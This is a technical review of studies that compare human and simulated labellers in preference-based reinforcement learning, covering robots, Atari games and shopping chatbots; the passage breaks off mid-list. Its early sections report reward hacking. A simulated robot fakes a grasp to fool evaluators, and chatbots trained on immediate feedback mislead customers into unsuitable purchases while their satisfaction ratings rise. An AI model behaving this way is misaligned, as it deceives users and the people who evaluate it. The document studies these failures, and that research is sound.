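OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot whose exploit looked right to evaluators. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat image and could not judge depth. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate. The post does not report how often this happened or how many labels the fix required.

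An oracle for the same task would read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator. It would always label the false grasp a failure, so the agent would have no reason to learn it. The measured success rate would be high and accurate, but it would not show what the same algorithm might do with human labellers.

The difference lies in what each labeller can see. Suppose that, partway through training, the robot grasps the object in 30% of attempts but can appear to grasp it, by putting its hand in front of the camera, in 90%. The oracle gives no credit for the second behaviour, but a viewer who cannot tell the two apart sees it succeed three times as often. The reward model will learn to score it highly, and training will reinforce it instead of improving the robot's grip. This can happen even when the viewer is careful and consistent, so adding random errors to an oracle does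 not reproduce it.

A simulated labeller could reproduce this illusion if the researcher restricted its information. The rule could score how much the hand and object overlap in the camera image, while the researcher graded the algorithm on whether the object left the table. An algorithm that scored well on the first measure and badly on the second would have learned to appear to grasp the object without lifting it. This labeller would be more like a person than one that reads the exact state and reverses 10% of its answers.

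### Advice rated before and after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models, then checked the result with people. They trained chatbots to advise customers in an online shop. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could read the products' features, so the customer had to rely on what it said.

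The training labels came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer. It read conversations with chatbots from two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these preferences and graded the chatbots by a separate measure, which they called true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the customer requires 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second about 0.77.

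When the simulated customer rated the service straight after the conversation, training widened the gap between satisfaction ratings and true utility. On a scale from −1 to 1, the satisfaction rating for one chatbot built on Llama-2-7B reached 0.97, while true utility fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product information did not give its resolution.

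Liang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of valuing an interaction. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the actual state of the world, and $U$ the benefit the customer ends up with. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible states of the world. The states are weighted on the left by the customer's beliefs, $b$, which the conversation has shaped, and on the right by a model of the world, $P$, which does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A chatbot can raise the left-hand value by making the customer more optimistic. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A customer who is 95% sure that a television meets the requirement expects the purchase to be worth 0.9.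 If the television in fact lacks 8K resolution, the purchase is worth −1.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the label later, after the simulated customer has made a choice and a language model has simulated the outcome. The customer then judges the service knowing whether the product met the requirement. With this change, the same chatbot's rating was only 0.41, but its true utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model itself simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because mistakes in the simulated outcome do not depend on what it said.

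Two hundred people then took part in a user study of two versions of another chatbot, built on Llama-3-8B. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, read prepared answers from one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

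| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant relation to whether it had helped them. This is direct evidence that a trained language model can mislead human evaluators without this showing in their ratings. Ten people in each group saw the same scenario with the same prepared answers, so tests that treat participants as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The shoppers also worked from an assigned requirement and did not spend their own money. But once they knew the outcome, their ratings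 of the two chatbots differed widely, in line with the gap in utility.

No person supplied the training labels, so the study does not show what a chatbot would learn from real customers. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with people in a separate test. For ten scenarios, 30 people each said which of two shops they preferred, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

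The labeller, a simulated customer, could expose this failure because it read only the conversation, while the grade depended on the product. If it had been an oracle with access to the list of features, it would have penalised every false claim, and the chatbot would probably have learned to be accurate.

Hindsight feedback also misses some failures, because customers learn only about the product they bought. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only a \$950 model, although a \$770 model also had them. After buying the dishwasher, the customer would have found that it met the requirement and would have had no reason to complain. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly talked out of buying would not discover the mistake either.

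### Grading with something the labeller did not use

The remedy for the shared rule is to grade the agent with people or with a second rule. People are the more direct test, and grading needs far fewer of them than training does. Liang and colleagues paid user study participants \$1.10 each for about five minutes, or about \$220 in total. Collecting the 10,000 training preferences from people at the same rate would have cost \$11,000. A researcher who trains with a simulated labeller can therefore afford to have people judge the finished agent, but not every agent produced during tuning.

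Human graders need better information than the labeller had. If the user study had ended with the first rating, the two chatbots would have scored the same. For a robot, better information could mean a second camera angle or a chance to inspect the object afterwards. Gathering this information slows grading, and some consequences take too long to wait for.

A second rule takes less effort to apply, but someone has to write it, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the first. It can also give an agent a low score for doing what the labeller wanted. Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, but the game's score rewards overtaking, so the agent would score poorly. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip. The robot trained on that function did flip, but they thought its flip was much less elegant than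 that of the robot trained on human feedback. If they had used the function to grade both robots, the less elegant one might well have scored higher.

A low score from a second rule is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports the score from the rule that produced the labels. If both scores are low, the algorithm probably failed to learn. If the labelling rule's score is high and the second rule's is low, as with the shopping chatbot's 0.97 and −0.71, the algorithm learned what the labels rewarded, and someone has to look at the behaviour to decide which rule is wrong.

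## People and simulated labellers on the same robots and Atari games, 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games, using labels from either people or a simulated labeller. Each human label usually taught the agent slightly less than a simulated one, but people did clearly better on two tasks, which the researchers attributed to reward shaping. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues made the same comparison on nine Atari games. People did better than the simulated labeller in one game and much worse in three, and the researchers attributed part of the shortfall to reward shaping.

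### Seven hundred answers for each robot

For each robot task, people answered 700 queries. The researchers compared the agent trained on their answers with agents that learned from 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels, and with one that learned directly from the true reward. They graded every agent by the true reward.

By this measure, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. At the lower end, the agent learned about as much from 700 human answers as from 350 oracle answers, so a team that used oracle experiments to estimate how many labels it needed would have to collect twice that number from people.

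The range is rough, partly because each oracle budget was twice the one before, which leaves wide gaps between the curves. Each oracle curve averages five runs, but each human curve shows only one, so a lucky or unlucky run could move a task a long way within the range. On two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, an author of the paper did the human labelling because time was short. An author knows what the benchmark rewards and how the system uses the answers, while the contractors who labelled the other six tasks knew neither the environments nor the algorithm.

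Ant, the four-legged robot, fell outside the range because human labels did significantly better than the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the contractors' guide, which put standing upright ahead of speed. A standing robot is ready to learn to walk, so a preference for standing rewards progress towards the goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

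OpenAI described such results as cases where the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward. In Ant, much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the labellers' guide. A program could follow the same instruction by comparing posture first and speed only in a tie. Christiano and colleagues did not report testing such a program, so the Ant result compares one rule applied by people with a different rule applied by a program. It doesn't show that human judgement added anything to the better rule.

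One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people respond to something closer to value than to reward, which would produce shaping without any instruction. This is close to the argument about regret that Knox and colleagues later tested. Another reviewer was troubled that oracle labels had sometimes beaten the true reward, even though they contain less information than that reward, and was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was better shaped. The published paper gives two other possible explanations, slight changes in the scale of the rewards and the bonus that encourages the agent to vary its actions.

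An agent trained on human labels may therefore beat one trained on the true reward without having learned anything extra from people, since an agent trained on an oracle's labels can do the same. The fairer comparison is with the oracle-trained agent, which has the same kind of reward model and the same settings. In Ant, the agent trained on human labels also outperformed the oracle-trained agent.

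### The missing Atari label counts

In the Atari experiments, people answered 5,500 queries per game. According to the paper's text, the oracle conditions used 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, the same numbers as for the robots. If that were true, people would have needed four to sixteen times as many labels to get similar results.

It is almost certainly a slip. The next few sentences are about agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels, and the paper's main finding for Atari is that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels; 3,300 is 40% fewer than 5,500. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, list its oracle scores at 3,300 and 5,500 labels. They give a Breakout score of 20 for both, but the 2017 text gives a score of 50 "with enough labels", so there was probably another condition with more than 5,500 labels.

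With the corrected numbers, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 oracle labels, or slightly worse, in most games. They often did about as well as 3,300 oracle labels, and in those cases a human label was worth roughly 0.6 of an oracle label. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the gap: labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour.

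A rough calculation shows how much mistakes alone could explain. If an answer to a two-way choice is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, it carries

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of information, compared with one bit for an answer that is always right. This comes to 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5% and 0.53 bits at 10%. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5% and 10% in their own human experiments. If the 2017 contractors were similar, ordinary carelessness could account for the whole shortfall of 40%, without any difference in what people wanted. The formula ignores ties and assumes random errors, so it can show only that the explanation is plausible.

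### Enduro and Q\*bert

Two games departed from this pattern in opposite directions. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. The oracle-trained agents scored zero with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained outperformed one trained on the true score with A3C, the learning algorithm behind the Atari agents. It performed about as well as an agent trained on the score with DQN, a different algorithm.

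Enduro is better evidence than Ant that human labellers contributed something of their own. The contractors' instructions were to favour passing cars and not being passed, with no mention of partial progress. The labellers seem to have added that criterion themselves, although this evidence also comes from a single run.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, while agents trained on oracle labels scored 5,000 with the smaller number of labels and 13,000 with the larger. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

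In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same research, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the Enduro results as superhuman and wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Q\*bert and Breakout. The paper, however, reports that oracle-trained agents improved substantially on Breakout, though they did not match ordinary reinforcement learning. The announcement gives no scores, so it is unclear whether "failed to work at all" refers only to the human-trained agent.

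### Nine games with recorded play

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and dropped Space Invaders because they had no recordings of people playing it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns points. Their human labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The agents trained on the contractors' labels had started by imitating recorded human play.

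The contractors gave 6,800 labels per game in one condition and 3,400 in another. At the researchers' assumed pace of 750 labels an hour, the larger set takes about nine hours.

Human labels gave better results than the oracle's only in Beamrider, a shooting game, probably because the contractors unintentionally shaped the reward. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in the other five games. As in 2017, the comparison used one human run and several oracle runs, in this case three.

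### Mistakes or a different goal

When an error-free oracle provides the labels, a poor score can't result from labelling mistakes or from the labeller judging by a goal other than the score. With people, either can be the cause, and more labels help only with mistakes.

To estimate the effect of labelling mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong labels at various rates. These runs used recorded play and 6,800 labels, like the larger human condition. If an oracle that errs as often as people do still trains a good agent, errors alone cannot explain why the human-trained agent did badly. At the contractors' error rates of 5 to 10%, mistakes had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

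That game is probably so sensitive because points are rare, which means most pairs of clips should be ties. Suppose only 200 of 6,800 pairs contain any points. If a labeller mistakenly picks a winner in 5% of the other 6,600, the result is 330 misleading labels, more than the 200 that could teach the agent how to score.

To look for different goals, the researchers included the human-trained models in their plots of learned reward against the game's score. In Enduro, models trained by people and by the oracle both followed the score well. In Q\*bert, the human-trained model missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but followed the score over 1,000 steps. Hero was similar. Missing such details did little harm, since agents in Q\*bert and Hero did about as well with human labels as with the oracle's.

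In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the human-trained models did not follow the score. The researchers traced this partly to what the labellers had rewarded:

- In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which cost nothing in the game's score, and the agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout they gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and collect an easy hit when play restarted.

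For example, if a hit earns 1 and a lost ball loses 0.2, an agent that misses a difficult ball and hits the easy one that follows earns 0.8, but it loses a point in Pong's own score. The labellers' priority is understandable, because a clip lasted 1.7 seconds and many clips of Pong must show no point being scored. In Breakout, the labellers may even have been following instructions, if the 2018 contractors were given the 2017 guide, which mentioned hitting the ball before it mentioned breaking the blocks.

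More human labels did help in Pong, where the human-trained agent improved significantly between 3,400 and 6,800 labels. The agent trained on the oracle's labels needed very few to learn the game. The contractors' answers evidently contained some information about winning, but 3,400 of them did not convey it well enough.

The evidence suggests that people judged clips by a goal other than the score in Pong and Breakout, and that in Montezuma's Revenge they both had a different goal and made mistakes. The two are hard to separate, though, because Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified a mistake. If they counted every label that contradicted the score, their 5 to 10% includes deliberate preferences, such as the dislike of deaths. Those contradictions would occur repeatedly on the same kind of clip and could do more harm than an equal number of random errors.

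The plots also favour the oracle because they compare the best of its three runs with the only available run of the human-trained model. The oracle's run also had the automatic labels from recorded play, which the human-trained model lacked. Those labels improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, so they may account for part of the gap there.

People also labelled clips less often than the oracle did, and neither analysis isolates the effect of this difference. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 training steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. The researchers sometimes saw an agent's score drop temporarily as its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. When labels arrive about a twelfth as often, the agent can continue such behaviour for longer before new labels correct it.

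Modified oracles would test this more directly. If an oracle that also punished every death produced the same passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge, the explanation based on goals would be much stronger. Adding the six-hour delay to an otherwise normal oracle would show how much of the damage the delay caused.

### When shaping helps and when it traps the agent

Ibarz and colleagues thought people might have an advantage in the games that require exploration, because they could reward promising strategies before the agent scored any points. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but these preferences created what the researchers called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier findings that people are bad at shaping rewards. That view is hard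 to reconcile with the results for Ant and Enduro, or with their own explanation for Beamrider.

One likely reason is the kind of behaviour people rewarded. Ant can stand upright at every step and still walk, so rewarding it for standing a thousand times does no harm. In Enduro, good play consists mostly of catching up with the car ahead. Exploration is different because entering a new room is useful once, but repeatedly returning to the doorway is not.

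The Atari reward model could not learn this distinction because its input was four consecutive frames, which do not show where the agent has been before. If people prefer clips in which the character heads for a door, the model can learn that heading for that door is good, but not that it is good only the first time. If walking back loses less reward than walking there gains, the agent can increase its total reward by pacing back and forth forever, as in the earlier goal example. A contractor may not notice, since in a 1.7-second clip the outward half of the trip looks just like exploration.

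The learning algorithms also differed. A3C learns from what the agent is currently doing, while the 2018 agents used versions of DQN, which estimates the value of each action and reuses stored experience. Ibarz and colleagues published scores for both algorithms with oracle labels and no recorded play:

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
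| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Enduro, A3C learned nothing from the oracle's labels in 2017, so human labels could help a great deal. In 2018, DQN learned the game from oracle labels without any help from shaping, and the human advantage disappeared. In Beamrider, the oracle-trained DQN scored less than half as much as A3C had, and a human advantage appeared in 2018. Human shaping may give an advantage mainly where the oracle-trained agent is weak. But Seaquest doesn't fit this idea, because the 2018 agents played it poorly and human labels brought no clear gain.

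Recorded play probably also made shaping less valuable, because the recordings already showed the 2018 agents where to go in the games that needed exploration. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the recordings provided the consistent guidance that human preferences had not.

Ant's contractors followed a priority that researchers had chosen. In 2018 the contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, so a preference for promising directions went beyond their instructions. Improvised shaping may be less coherent than designed shaping, particularly when several people do it, although Enduro's labellers also improvised and their shaping worked.

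The two studies differed in the games, the algorithm and the agent's starting point, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributed. The kind of behaviour being rewarded seems the most convincing explanation, because it accounts for Ant and Enduro as well as the reward pits. Before training, a team could therefore check whether an agent that kept repeating the preferred behaviour would still be doing the task.

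### Using the score to grade human-trained agents

Both teams graded the human-trained agents by the benchmark's reward or the game's score, which the oracle's labels were also based on. This favours the oracle, since any difference between a person's goal and the score counts against the person. The wins by agents trained on human labels in Ant, Enduro and Beamrider are therefore more impressive than they look.

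The losses are harder to interpret. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the agents may have failed by the contractors' standard as well as by the score, but neither team reported asking contractors to judge the finished agents. If a contractor wanted the character in Montezuma's Revenge to stay alive, and the agent did so by doing very little, the low score reflects a disagreement about the task rather than a failure to learn. But the contractors also liked exploration, so a passive agent probably would not have satisfied them. People who valued hits in Pong probably did not want an agent that dropped the ball on purpose, either.

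The same problem affects the efficiency figures. "Half as efficient" describes how quickly human labels raise the benchmark's reward. Someone who consistently taught a slightly different task would seem inefficient even if the agent learned that task at full speed. The bias is probably smaller on the robots, where the priorities in the guide were mostly close to the reward and the researchers had removed the penalties that people could not see.

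In Q\*bert, it hardly matters how the agent is graded. The guide asked contractors to favour changing the colour of as many blocks as possible, so an agent that could not finish the first level had failed at the task they were trying to teach.

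## Later tests with crowds and recorded human labels

The 2017 and 2018 studies trained only one agent per task on each set of human labels, so a lucky run or a careless contractor could change the result. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reduced both risks in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by having 50 people judge every pair of clips and repeating each training run ten times.

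### Fifty people for every pair

The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, the researchers trained agents on the crowd's labels, on an oracle's labels and directly on the true reward. They used a version of PEBBLE and trained each agent for 500,000 steps. Labels arrived in ten rounds between steps 10,000 and 190,000.

In each round, participants compared 200 pairs of clips. They could choose either clip, call the pair equal or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs labelled "cannot tell", at most 27 per round, and used 100 of the rest for training. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

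Such a crowd is a more reliable labeller than most projects could afford. If each person independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, a majority of 50 people picks it about 90% of the time. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people's shared judgement resembles the oracle's, but it doesn't show well how an agent would learn from a single contractor who gets tired. All ten human-label runs drew labels from the same pool of answers, so the spread between them does not show how much a different crowd would have changed the result.

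### The crowd's early lead

The agents explored without any task before the first round, so the researchers could show the same clips for all three tasks and give both labellers the same pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of first-round labels and trained an agent on it for another 20,000 steps.

| Task | Normalised return, crowd labels | Normalised return, oracle labels | Label agreement |
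|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

These returns are relative to an agent trained on the true reward for the same short time, so a value near 1 does not mean the robot could run.

The crowd and the oracle agreed least on running, where the returns were closest. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two labellers can produce similar agents without agreeing closely. That conclusion is based on only three tasks, and the agreement figures probably understate how often the labellers agreed. The crowd sometimes declared ties in this round but the oracle never did, so each tie counts as a disagreement. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for running were ties, the two would have agreed on nearly three quarters of the remaining pairs.

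The researchers attribute the crowd's early lead to its ties. That explanation fits the B-Pref experiments, in which a labeller that called close pairs equal sometimes trained an agent better than the oracle did. But a program can also call ties, so the lead may depend little on human judgement. Running B-Pref's Equal labeller on the same 200 pairs would have tested this.

The lead also didn't last. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, normalised returns under the two kinds of label were within 0.02 of each other on every task. The abstract's claim that human feedback works better at the start of training is based on the separate first-round test.

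### Closer agreement and worse agents

After the last round of labels, the agents trained by the oracle pulled ahead. These are the average normalised returns from step 190,000 to step 500,000:

| Task | Crowd labels | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Their measure of agreement among the participants, Fleiss' kappa, makes this doubtful:

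$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer to the same pair, and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how common each answer was overall. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 40%, a kappa of 0.1 means two participants agreed 46% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means they agreed 67% of the time.

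Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the comparisons had become harder, people would presumably have agreed less. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that the choices seem to have become easier, perhaps because one clip was clearly better in more of the pairs.

Alternatively, people may have come to agree on something that the reward doesn't measure. The results for standing support this best. By the eighth round, participants agreed with one another more on standing than on the other two tasks, yet over training as a whole they agreed with the oracle least on standing. Standing also had the largest gap in returns. For example, a robot standing with bent knees might look fine to viewers but lose reward for its height, although the researchers do not report whether this happened. They graded every agent by the true reward and did not ask the crowd to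 judge the finished agents.

The gap may also have arisen because the reward model trained on the crowd's labels was less reliable on behaviour that nobody had judged. The gap opened when labelling stopped, and for the remaining 310,000 steps the agents trained on reward models that no longer changed. Ibarz and colleagues had seen agents exploit frozen reward models in Atari games. Collecting labels until the end of training would show how much of the gap came from freezing the reward models.

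The finished agents' behaviour is also hard to infer from their return. In a published frame of the "walking" robot, both feet are off the ground, so it is running. It is hard to tell whether the "running" robot ever has both feet off the ground at once, and Metcalf and colleagues note that the two behaviours may be swapped. The crowd's instructions for walking came from the 2017 guide, which put moving to the right first. If the true reward resembled the walking formula described earlier, which caps speed and checks posture, it would not have penalised running either.

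### Keeping only the labels people agree on

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether dropping disputed pairs improves the data. Using the first-round labels, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

| Task | Random pairs | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
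| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

The disputed pairs gave the worst results, but the pairs with the most agreement did worse than a random sample on two of the three tasks. People agree most when one clip is obviously better, so selecting for agreement probably removes the close pairs and ties that stop a reward model from exaggerating small differences. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the two selected sets had 27 pairs in common, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear.

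### One learning method is not enough

In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues write that the results justify using synthetic labellers to develop preference-learning methods and run ablations. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they warn that findings about an algorithm's performance may not generalise to human labellers, although they think the findings are likely to generalise until the final round of feedback. That exception is of limited use, since researchers usually want to know how good the agent is at the end.

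The experiment also used only one learning method, whereas development and ablation both involve choosing between alternatives. For that choice, ranking the methods correctly matters more than predicting their returns accurately. Suppose two methods score 0.90 and 0.80 with an oracle. If they score 0.65 and 0.55 with people, the oracle scores were far too high, but a researcher who relied on them still chose the better method. If they score 0.80 and 0.85 with people, the oracle scores were closer to the truth, but the researcher chose the worse method. Researchers have to run several methods under both kinds of label to find out which case is more typical.

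### Three reward models on recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded trajectories, which makes such a comparison practical because every method can use the same human labels. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares three reward models this way on 12 datasets. The datasets cover a four-legged robot finding its way through a maze, a one-legged or two-legged robot moving forward, and a robot arm lifting a cube or putting a can in a bin.

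The standard reward model scores each step on its own. The second has a memory, so the reward for a step can depend on what came before. The researchers' own model, Preference Transformer, also decides how much each step should count:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w_t^1 \hat{r}_t^1}{\exp \sum_t w_t^1 \hat{r}_t^1 + \exp \sum_t w_t^2 \hat{r}_t^2}$$

The reward $\hat{r}_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment, so a fall or a turn towards the goal can count more than the steps around it. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the standard one.

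Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves and generated oracle labels. They trained agents with the same algorithm under all three reward models, with eight runs each. In the table, scores for the mazes and for hopping and walking run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, while scores for the robot arm are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | Model with memory | Preference Transformer |
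|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Oracle | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Mazes | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | Oracle | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The models ranked in the same order under both kinds of label in the mazes and on the robot arm. In hopping and walking, Preference Transformer moved from second to first, but only because of one hopping dataset on which scores varied enormously between runs. Without that dataset, it ranked first under both kinds of label. On five of the 12 individual datasets, the best model depended on the kind of label, but the margins were mostly smaller than the spread between runs.

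The size of the advantage was less consistent between oracle and human labels. On the hopping and walking tasks, Preference Transformer beat the standard model by half a point with oracle labels and by 21 points with human labels. A researcher with only oracle labels would have seen little reason to use it for these tasks.

The human labels may have suited the new model unusually well. The labellers knew the idea behind it, that viewers respond to critical moments, and their instructions told them to mark down a walker that was about to fall even if it had travelled further. Kim and colleagues defend using expert labellers by arguing that crowd labels can be noisy. The researchers, who had also provided the labels, compared the finished maze agents without knowing which model had trained them and preferred Preference Transformer's. This comparison at least checks the result by something other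 than the task's reward.

### Six methods and a hired crowd

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people without experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. They gave these workers five worked examples per task and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs the researchers had labelled. On a driving task, these steps raised the workers' agreement with the researchers to 98%. Although the workers had no stake in the result, they had learned to label by the researchers' standard.

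The experiment covered six methods, combining three offline algorithms with two reward models. The algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, differ in how they keep an agent from overrating actions that the recordings do not contain. One reward model was the standard one and the other was based on Preference Transformer. On nine datasets of simulated robots walking, hopping and running, the average scores over three runs were:

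| Method | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, standard model | 74.8 (1st) | 51.9 (5th) |
| IQL, standard model | 73.7 (2nd) | 73.3 (1st) |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (3rd) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4th) | 71.8 (2nd) |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5th) | 55.7 (4th) |
| CQL, standard model | 50.9 (6th) | 50.1 (6th) |

The method that ranked first with oracle labels dropped to fifth with crowd labels. It did worse with crowd labels on all nine datasets, so a single bad run cannot explain the drop. Yuan and colleagues describe crowd labels as competitive with synthetic ones in most environments, which is true of the other five methods in this table but not of this one. Someone who had used the oracle results to choose a method for human labels would have chosen this method.

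The order of the algorithms was more stable in the mazes and in tasks with a robot hand. Whichever labels the researchers used, both versions of IQL beat both versions of CQL, which in turn beat both versions of TD3BC.

The ranking of the reward models was less stable. Each of the three algorithms was tested with and without the transformer in three groups of tasks. The transformer did better in four of the nine comparisons with oracle labels and in eight of the nine with crowd labels. Some margins were tiny and each dataset had only three runs, but Kim and colleagues had also found that the transformer gained more from human labels.

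A likely reason is that the oracle and the standard model both base preferences on summed rewards, so oracle labels favour that model. This bias should matter less when researchers compare algorithms that use the learned reward in different ways, because those algorithms make no assumptions about how the labeller chose. But TD3BC's fall shows that the results for a particular combination of algorithm and reward model can depend heavily on the labels.

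For Atari games and driving, Yuan and colleagues used only one algorithm, so the results do not show whether rankings of algorithms carry over. But they complicate the earlier picture of people as weaker labellers. In all five Atari games, the average score was higher with crowd labels than with oracle labels, although in three games the difference was well within the spread between runs. In Breakout, the average was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with oracle labels. In Q\*bert, it was about 11,300 with crowd labels and 8,200 with oracle labels.

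Human labels had worked badly for Q\*bert in 2017 and for Breakout in 2018. The recordings, which came from a partly trained player, may explain part of the difference. CQL discourages actions that the recordings do not contain, so an agent would find it harder to discover a trick like dropping the ball to collect an easy hit when play restarts.

The driving agents succeeded in 71% of attempts on average with crowd labels, 63% with oracle labels and 70% with the reward function itself. That function combined eight rewards and penalties, and the researchers had refined it over several rounds. Success rate is a fairer basis for comparison than the reward function, which supplied the oracle's labels.

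### When the recordings do most of the work

In offline tests, good recordings can produce a good agent even if the reward model has learned nothing. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* checked for this by setting every reward to zero and training an agent with IQL. On a two-legged walker dataset that was half expert behaviour, the agent scored 100.7, compared with 109.9 for one trained with the true reward. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, all three reward models scored between 108 and 111 on this dataset with both kinds of label. These similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that the labels were equally good.

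On a hopping dataset without expert recordings, zero rewards gave a score of 28 and the true reward 87.5, so the labels should matter much more. But the published results for that dataset conflict:

- With their own labels, Kim and colleagues got a score of 12 from the standard reward model, compared with 63 from oracle labels.
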